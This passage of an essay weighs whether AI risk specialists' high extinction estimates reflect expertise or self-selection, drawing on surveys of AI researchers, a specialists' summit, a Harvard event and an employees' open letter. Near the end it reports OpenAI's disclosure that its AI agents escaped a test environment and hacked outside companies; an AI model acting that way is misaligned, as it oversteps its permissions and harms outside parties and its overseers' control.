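Loss of control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was 10%, compared with 5% for any route. The last column shows that the two groups answered much alike, with 47% giving at least 10% for any route and 51% for loss of control. Because people favor round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A difference of four points between groups of this size could be chance, so a factor of two between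 the medians of two surveys may mean very little.

The mean for the second question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. All of these figures predate the rapid progress of the past two years. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Nobody gave a probability of extinction, so the poll can't show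 whether the 5% median has changed.

### What specialists expect

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers were between 14% and 50%.

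The closest match to the summit question in Grace's surveys is the one about the next 100 years, which had a median answer of 5%. But the summit question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war. Its respondents also answered more than two years later, and they were leaders in the field, who may be more worried than the average person working in it. The gap on AI alone could therefore be smaller than fivefold.

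The entry ratio gives a rough comparison with philosophy. At least three quarters of the summit respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 41% of the AI authors. If self-selection produced the whole difference, and AI authors stand in for the people who might have become specialists, the ratio for an estimate of 10% or more is at least

(0.75/0.25) ÷ (0.41/0.59) ≈ 4

The ratio for theism was about 17. But the figure of 4 is only a minimum. If nine in ten summit respondents gave estimates of 10% or more, which the published quartiles allow, the ratio would be about 13.

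Older surveys of specialists produced a wide range of answers. In August 2020 a team surveyed 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports a survey he sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. He asked one question about the existential risk from doing too little technical safety research, and another about the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

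Bensinger's questions were narrower than the other survey's because they left out catastrophes that people might cause by using AI as they intended. His respondents should therefore have given lower estimates, but they gave higher ones. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other team included more small groups, so the difference may come from which specialists each survey reached. Different definitions may also have contributed.

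The gap between specialists and AI researchers nearly disappears in one comparison that used the same wording for both groups. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting project by Karger and colleagues, in which 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%, and the superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasting, gave 0.38%. The 95% intervals for the specialists (1.9% to 14%) and the AI experts (0.5% to 10%) overlap substantially, so the two groups may not have differed at all.

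Part of the explanation is probably that the question left out disempowerment. One attendee at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control of their future. A specialist with this view will give an estimate close to other researchers' in a survey about extinction alone, but quite a different one if the survey includes both outcomes.

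An older survey found a larger gap. Müller and Bostrom ran it in the early 2010s and describe it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave existential catastrophe a probability of around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research gave around 7%. This comparison is only a loose guide because not everyone in a speculative field is a risk specialist.

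People without a career in the field can evidently give estimates as high as a specialist's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, taken before it began. Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The mean was well above the summit leaders' 34%. The paper attributes the difference from Grace's results partly to self-selection, and also to a change in the wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and the time between the surveys.

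### A survey of specialists and other researchers together

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) put the same statements to safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where he was doing the project. He received 111 responses (about 10%). All respondents had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year.

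Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The second column below gives the share of all participants who agreed, and the other columns give each group's average rating.

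| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
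| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The averages in the safety researchers' column seem to come from only seven or eight people. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and his percentages for the different careers are consistent with a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. The averages in the table, however, are consistent with a group of seven. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship, so they had probably been reading and talking together.

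AI risk specialists and academic AI researchers were furthest apart on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They differed by 1.70 points, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation of all the answers (1.19). For comparison, 78% of philosophers of religion and 17% of other philosophers are theists. If inclination toward theism follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, their averages are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. By this measure, the gap in AI is nearly as large as the one in philosophy. With only seven specialists, however, the 95% confidence interval for the AI gap runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. The gap is probably real, but it could be a third the size of the one in philosophy or somewhat larger than it.

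Specialists and other researchers were much closer on whether AI systems will develop self-preservation drives, even though this claim is an important step in many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous. Other researchers seem to differ from specialists in being more confident that people could switch off a misbehaving system, and more doubtful that AGI is near or that current methods will lead to it.

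Field emphasizes as a point of consensus that 77% of participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78%). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could easily agree, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Since 43% of participants thought such risks were generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

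### Familiarity with the arguments

Before responding to the statements, participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. These were the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests), scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people), instrumental convergence (the prediction that AIs with different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on) and coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

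In Field's survey, 33% of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

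The participants who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

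He suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. On this training-effect reading, people who read the arguments become worried, and many AI researchers haven't read them. This is reasonable, since a person can spend a career improving image recognition without needing to learn about instrumental convergence.

Self-selection would produce the same correlation, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who think the subject is science fiction.

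The seven specialists may also account for much of the correlation. They were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated, and they knew the safety concepts better. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, the seven would produce a correlation of about −0.16 in the sample of 86, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the rest. Calculating the correlation for academics and industry staff alone would show whether it holds without them.

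Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the argument behind it. Half the participants agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, though most knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the specialists' term for a closely related idea. Some had presumably come across the argument in different terms or worked it out for themselves.

An AI researcher could apply Field's reasoning to the more concerned participants, who were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. Perhaps they worry because they don't know enough machine learning, just as skeptics may be skeptical because they don't know the safety literature. Many AI researchers hold something like this view. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings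 of AI research, 55% said almost entirely or to a large extent.

Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on the training effect. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Afterwards the participants rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to establish that the passages had any effect, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the magazine article did.

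This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and a student who spends two years on the literature might react quite differently. Each passage also had only about 22 readers, because only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

Grace's larger surveys provide a partial check, because her team asked participants how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They report that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Seniority had little effect on these estimates, so long experience in AI research doesn't seem to make people more worried.

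The difference is too small to explain the typical answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace looks separately at participants who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, including some who couldn't remember thinking about it at all. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. So the typical AI author's estimate doesn't depend on having studied the arguments, though the specialists' much higher estimates might.

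### Who answers the surveys

Self-selection can affect these studies twice, because people choose whether to work on AI risk and then whether to answer a questionnaire about it. Researchers who worry about the risk may be more likely to respond than those who dismiss it. This can inflate the estimates for AI researchers in general, which would make the gap between them and specialists look smaller than it is.

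On the question about long-run effects in Grace's 2023 survey, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the true share among all the invited researchers were 50%, those who gave 5% or more would have had to respond at about 1.4 times the rate of the others, and if it were 25%, at about four times the rate. A fourfold difference would be surprising, but a difference of 1.4 times would not be, since women responded at only about two thirds of the overall rate. The finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously is therefore fairly secure, but the exact median is less so.

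Grace's team tried to keep opinions about risk from affecting who responded. They wrote individually to every author whose address they could find, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid participants and sent many reminders. People could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the later questions on extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues used similar recruiting methods for a larger survey in 2025 and had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

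Grace thinks AI risk specialists were probably more likely than others to take part, since some wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Nearly all specialists would presumably have said this, so specialists can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.

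Her best evidence is the 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject, and who therefore had little reason to answer or ignore a survey because of it. However, their estimates are also the least informative, because someone with no considered view may write 5% simply to mean "unlikely". Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

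Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers might be susceptible to the same effect, though perhaps less so because of their quantitative training. They also note that people with more practice in thinking about AI risk gave higher estimates, although one might expect practice to lower them. But worried people are also the most likely to have thought about AI risk, so the higher estimates may reflect their existing worry rather than their practice.

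Field's survey had fewer protections against self-selection. His consent form told people that the survey would assess their familiarity with AI safety concepts, and 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the final third. He acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond and skeptics less likely. To address this, he reported results for academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately. This prevents a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the overall average, but it can't correct the academics' average if mostly worried academics replied.

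Surveys of specialists have higher response rates, 56% for the August 2020 survey and about 38% for Bensinger's. Bensinger still advised against drawing strong conclusions because some people's views may have affected whether they replied, and many respondents added caveats that the totals leave out.

The organizers of the 2026 summit also chose whom to invite, and they acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that existential risk deserved attention. One critic objected that the organizers had favored people who shared a particular set of ideas. The critic guessed that attendees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. It isn't clear whether this selection raised or lowered the median estimate of 25%. Another commenter listed schools of thought outside that circle, including academic machine-learning researchers, who might have given lower estimates,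 and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have given higher ones.

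## How people enter and leave AI risk work

Some people who worry about AI have noticed that their field might resemble the philosophy of religion. In the LessWrong post *Is my view contrarian?*, a writer who expected advanced AI to turn out extremely badly asked which experts he should check his views against. He started with his atheism. Most specialists in the arguments about God are theists, but he thought nearly all of them had been theists before they knew the arguments, so he doubted that their agreement was much evidence for theism.

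He then had trouble finding the right experts on AI. The most-cited AI researchers seemed less pessimistic than he was, but he thought they usually hadn't read much about AI's long-term effects. He counted himself among the people who had, but they had no standard credential and no record of predicting such things unusually well. They had also chosen the subject. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, for example, is unlikely to build a career around its arrival.

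One commenter reworded the sentences about God to apply to AI. In that version, people who don't believe in unfriendly AI are unlikely to spend their careers on arcane arguments about it, so most specialists believe in it, and nearly all of them did so before they knew the arguments. Another commenter called this a false analogy, saying that a child can believe in God at five because the parents do, but nobody raises children to believe in unfriendly AI, and people have to know some of the arguments even to understand the claim. A third pointed to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Someone else replied that people who picture a dangerous AI imagine a clumsy rampage, and that few of them share the specialists' worry that AI might wipe out humanity through indifference.

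Few AI risk specialists can have been raised to believe in AI risk, so most are probably closer to the student who enters philosophy of religion because an argument convinced her than to the one who grew up devout. But even before they hear any arguments about AI, people differ in how far they trust long, speculative ones. If the field attracts the more trusting people, its members will rate its arguments highly even if none of them was raised to believe the conclusion.

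### A field with a goal

Self-selection is in one respect a bigger problem in AI risk work than in the philosophy of religion. The work aims to reduce a danger, so people who think the danger is negligible have no reason to do it. An atheist who spends a career arguing that God doesn't exist is still a full member of the philosophy of religion, because that field is defined by a question rather than a goal.

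How strictly this applies depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition on which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could work in AI safety by making medical software more reliable. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the definition doesn't fit how people in the field talk, partly because many of them describe the field in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. On that narrower description, a survey finding that most people in the field worry about catastrophic risks would be a little like a survey finding that most priests are theists, which is to be expected.

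The comparison with priests goes too far, though, because a person can work on a danger without thinking it likely. An engineer who inspects dams expects most of them to hold. Even a 2% chance of human extinction could justify a career spent working to prevent it.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives an idea of how a minimum level of concern for entering the field would affect specialists' estimates. Of the AI authors, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and 38% gave at least 10%. If only the first group could become specialists, about two thirds of those eligible (38 out of 58) would give at least 10%. The median would then be at least 10%, compared with 5% for all the AI authors, even though nobody had changed their mind. It might still fall well short of the 25% median at the 2026 summit, so a 5% minimum may not be enough to explain the specialists'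 estimates.

### Hearing the arguments out

People also enter the field in stages. They hear the arguments, find them worth pursuing, get a job or a grant, and stay. If worried people are more likely than others to get through each stage, their advantages multiply, so a field can be strongly self-selected even if no single stage filters strongly. The comparison of summit attendees with AI authors in the last section implied that people who put the risk at 10% or more were at least four times as likely as others to end up as specialists. An advantage of only 1.4 to 1 at each of four stages would produce roughly that ratio (1.4⁴ ≈ 4). An advantage of 2 to 1 at each stage would produce a ratio of 16, close to the ratio of 17 for theism.

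Many AI researchers have never heard of AI alignment. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* summarizes Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of it. Those who hadn't can't have avoided the field because they rejected its arguments. Similarly, few philosophers can have avoided decision theory because of a view on Newcomb's problem. Gates's interviewees varied in their willingness to work on alignment.

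A persuasive argument usually isn't enough to make someone act, and often it shouldn't be. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes reading rival theories of ancient history and finding them all convincing. Since they couldn't all be true, the writer concluded that he was gullible on the subject and went back to trusting archaeology professors over authors who thought Venus was a comet. An AI researcher who hears a clever argument for human extinction may make the same choice. If so, those who go on to the next stage will disproportionately be people who trust their own judgment of unusual arguments, including both independent thinkers and gullible people.

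The economist Philip Trammell, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, worked out what happens when people face this choice repeatedly. In his model, how compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error. People who find the first round of arguments weak drop out, the rest hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of those who know the arguments in depth believe the conclusion, but only because the others left early.

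This effect can be large. Suppose a case has ten steps, 90% of people accept any given step, and their judgments of different steps are independent. Anyone who rejects a step stops reading. About 39% of readers reach the tenth step (0.9⁹), and 90% of them accept it, so a survey of people who had read the whole case would find nine in ten convinced. If everyone read all ten steps, only about 35% would accept every one (0.9¹⁰).

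The believers would also feel very secure. Each skeptic stopped at a step that 90% of people accept, so each skeptic's objection looks like an obvious mistake to nearly everyone else.

This can happen whether or not the conclusion is true, and a survey of specialists doesn't count the people who dropped out. But the model is too simple, because some skeptics read everything and publish replies, and people sometimes accept a conclusion while doubting one of the arguments for it.

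One commenter on the post complained instead that critics of AI risk had engaged badly with the arguments. The commenter had since met better critics but still thought none had shown that AI isn't extremely risky. The person who posted the link agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments. But it can only be weak evidence, because in Trammell's model a believer would think most critics had made a simple error even if the critics were right.

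### Community, courses and jobs

In late 2020, Eli Rose collected some of the best data on the next stages in a survey for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI risk work. The 217 respondents were mostly doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes reducing AI risk. On average, they were 20 when they first heard of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) or related ideas. Only 9% had heard of them by 16.

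These ages suggest that respondents came to AI risk by a different route from the one most philosophers of religion take into their field. An interest that starts at twenty is unlikely to come from childhood but usually precedes a career, so many respondents probably became interested in the ideas before they had any professional knowledge of them.

When respondents named the largest influences on their work, they gave about 40% of the credit to organizations, 30% to specific people, and 15% to books, articles and other content. Rose had asked what increased their expected impact on the world, not what convinced them, so a mentor who only helped with a job application would count. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to local effective altruism groups. A student who took up AI risk at one of these universities has some reason to share G.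 A. Cohen's worry about having studied at Oxford, because they might have ignored the subject if they had studied elsewhere.

Newcomers then try to recruit others. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post about bringing people into AI safety, describes a recruit who reasons that finding two similar people would multiply their impact. The post warns that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research. Recruiting this way would also tend to fill the field with friends of its members, who are likely to think as they do.

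Recruitment and training are hard to separate in AI safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People drawn in by a prize learn which problems the community considers important as they work on their entries. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. One such strength is regular criticism from colleagues who don't share a field's assumptions.

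Courses attract people who already want to join the field. The analysis that reported Gates's interviews also covers a survey about an introductory AI safety course. The vast majority of its 61 respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. However, the organizers had announced the survey on LessWrong, which people who took the course and lost interest had little reason to read.

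Belief can affect who joins an organization, even in jobs that don't require it. An employee of the funder Coefficient Giving recalled finding an IT post there on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, and being especially impressed by the funder's approach to AI safety. This is a single anecdote, but applicants for research jobs, which are much closer to the mission, presumably care about AI safety at least as much.

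A salary or grant then gives people a reason to keep their views. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worried that a movement to solve certain problems with advanced AI would create people whose identities, livelihoods and status depended on having good solutions. This would bias researchers' estimates of the risk upward, by giving them a motive to believe that the danger is real, and downward, by giving them a motive to believe that their own work will help. Philosophers of religion with grants like Kraay's face less of this pressure.

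### The people who leave

The least data exists on people who leave. Rose acknowledges that the survey consists mainly of success stories and contains very little about people who started toward longtermist work and then turned away. Anyone completely put off by the ideas would not have been invited to take part.

Leaving AI risk work is probably less noticeable than leaving philosophy of religion, where Keith Parsons's renunciation at least made news on the blogs. A safety researcher who stops believing in the risk has skills that AI companies want, so moving to one looks like an ordinary change of job. Others may leave because they have come to think catastrophe is nearly certain and research is pointless. Attrition could therefore remove people at both extremes, and without records of who left and why, its effect on the field's median estimate of the risk is uncertain.

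Some people with doubts do join the field and stay. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI authors, recalled in her talk *Will AI end everything?* that on her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger named Anna Salamon told her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced but said she would think about it, and she later built a career around the question. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter, describes Paul Christiano, then one of the field's best-known researchers, as finding the existing case for AI risk not very compelling.

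Others became more worried after they got involved. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* is by someone who had followed the subject for a while and grown more confident that the risk was serious. The writer sorted the remaining reasons for doubt into those that should affect a person's estimate and those that probably shouldn't. The second group included an instinct to disagree with other effective altruists. Discounting that instinct is reasonable, but a careful person in the field would also need to discount the instinct to agree with them.

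### The people who build AI

Self-selection should also affect AI developers. People who expect AI to cure diseases have more reason to build it than people who think it is very likely to be disastrous. Developers also have more money at stake than risk specialists, because their salaries and shares depend on the technology's success. An outsider who discounts the specialists' alarm on these grounds should also discount the developers' reassurance.

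Pew Research Center (2025) compared AI experts with 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Pew also found that 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI.

If self-selection produced the whole difference, people who expected a positive effect would have to be about six times as likely as everyone else to become AI experts:

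(0.56/0.44) ÷ (0.17/0.83) ≈ 6

The answers about concern give almost the same ratio. This ratio is of the same order of magnitude as the minimum of 4 for AI risk specialists, so the two groups may be about equally self-selected, in opposite directions. Knowledge could also explain the experts' answers, since they have seen what the technology can do. Pew's question covered much more than extinction, so a person could expect AI to help the country on balance and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

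An older analysis, AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, uses "optimistic" differently, to mean expecting human-level AI soon, whether or not it will be safe. In a collection of public predictions, researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. That second group expected it earlier than people outside AI, perhaps by several decades, though the samples were small. AI Impacts reasoned that people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, and concluded that experts' predictions were probably too early. It acknowledged that expertise could also explain the gaps.

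Developments since then suggest that a group's self-selection is not a reason to believe the opposite of what it believes. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement that included the claim that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. Those companies are self-selected too, and they may be wrong. But if they are even roughly right, the optimists' forecasts were more accurate than they would have been after a correction of several decades for self-selection.

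The same person can hold both kinds of optimism, and they have different consequences. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in fifty. AI companies also attract people who fear the technology and want careful people to build it. Self-selection therefore doesn't have to make developers less worried on every question, though Pew's results suggest it makes them more hopeful overall.

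### Late converts

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create modern AI and became publicly alarmed about it only in 2023, after decades in research. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio shifted his work toward safety. Neither had entered AI because he feared it, and their interests and reputations gave them reasons to keep thinking it was safe. Under Barnett's test, agreement is informative if one could not have expected it beforehand, so their alarm is stronger evidence than that of two people who joined the field as worried students.

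Bengio would appear in survey data as a case of self-selection because he already thought the risk was serious when he began to specialize in it, even though he had changed his mind after a long career working on the technology.

People who announce that they have become worried about AI risk attract more attention than people who quietly stop worrying. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a similar effect with ten imaginary authors, each of whom writes a book about the year 2050 and expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books finds only early ones. Similarly, suppose that 100 researchers become worried in a given year and 100 stop worrying. If one in five of the first group says so in public, and one in fifty of the second, the public hears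 of 20 people who became worried and 2 who stopped, even though the number of worried researchers hasn't changed.

One way around this is to choose the group before looking at what its members think. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who still dismisses fears of extinction. Two of that year's three winners, then, came to take those fears seriously. That is more informative than a list of famous converts, but it is only three people, and the reason for looking at that year's prize is that two of its winners changed their minds.

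### The employees' letter

Many more people signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had more than 1,200 signatures from employees of AI companies by the day after it appeared. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

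Some of the coverage overstated this request. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down, but in the statement they had asked only for the means to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (quoted in Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

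The personal comments on the statement's website also vary widely. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, pointed out that its wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. He still took the statement as unmistakable proof that many employees were terrified. Those two claims don't fit together well, since a person could sign as a precaution without expecting a disaster.

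He also reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had about a fifth of these employees and half of the signatures. Former OpenAI employees founded the company with safety as a stated aim, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to join it. This self-selection could explain much of its lead, but so could the example set by its chief executive and several co-founders, who signed. The Decoder notes that safety researchers were also well represented. By Barnett's test, the signature of someone who leads a safety team adds little information, and the 199 signatures from Google may be more informative than the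 546 from Anthropic.

Some signatories said they had changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Events may have changed other people's views. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace AI development. Altman was a leading advocate of rapid progress, and nobody had recruited him as a risk specialist. A change of mind that follows a surprising event is better evidence of danger than one that follows a new job in AI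 safety, though one breach is stronger evidence about the security of current systems than about the chance of extinction.

The 96% of employees who didn't sign are harder to interpret, because people who are still worried may also stay silent. Some must have disagreed with the statement, but others may not have seen it, may have thought it too weak, or may have feared the consequences of signing. Current and former employees complained in an earlier open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

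## Evidence that could separate expertise from self-selection on AI risk

A survey taken at one time can't show whether people became concerned about AI before or after they learned about it. Some researchers have instead tracked people's estimates of the risk as they heard the arguments or debated opponents for months, and have scored their forecasts against what happened. In each of these tests, the results should differ somewhat depending on whether expertise or self-selection explains the concern.

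### An evening at Harvard

If expertise explains specialists' high estimates, hearing the arguments should raise other people's estimates, and those who already know the arguments should start out more worried. If self-selection explains the high estimates, people should be worried before they know much, and hearing the arguments should change their estimates little.

The Harvard survey took place on March 11, 2026, at a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares co-wrote the paper on the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and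 After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people moving up, 6 moving down and 54 staying in the same range. The results varied with how much people said they had known about the arguments:

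| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' result looks like a training effect, much clearer than the one in Field's reading experiment. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event. Those who had just heard something surprising may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

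Only two of the self-described experts moved, both downward. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one-in-four chance of both moving down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. This explanation may be right, but two people are too few to establish it.

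Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with the estimates, although the expertise explanation predicts that people who knew the arguments well would arrive more worried than newcomers. In Field's survey, by contrast, familiarity and concern were positively correlated.

The audience had selected itself, however, which could hide a real link. People who know little about AI risk would probably attend a talk about a book with that title only if they were already worried, while experts might go out of professional interest. The newcomers in the room would then be more worried than newcomers in general. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates given the same statement in a 2024 survey.

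The event raised the audience's mean estimate by about 6 points, but their mean beforehand was already about 34 points higher than the mean in Grace's survey of AI authors. Even allowing for the other differences between the two surveys, the makeup of the audience probably affected the final estimates more than what they heard at the event did.

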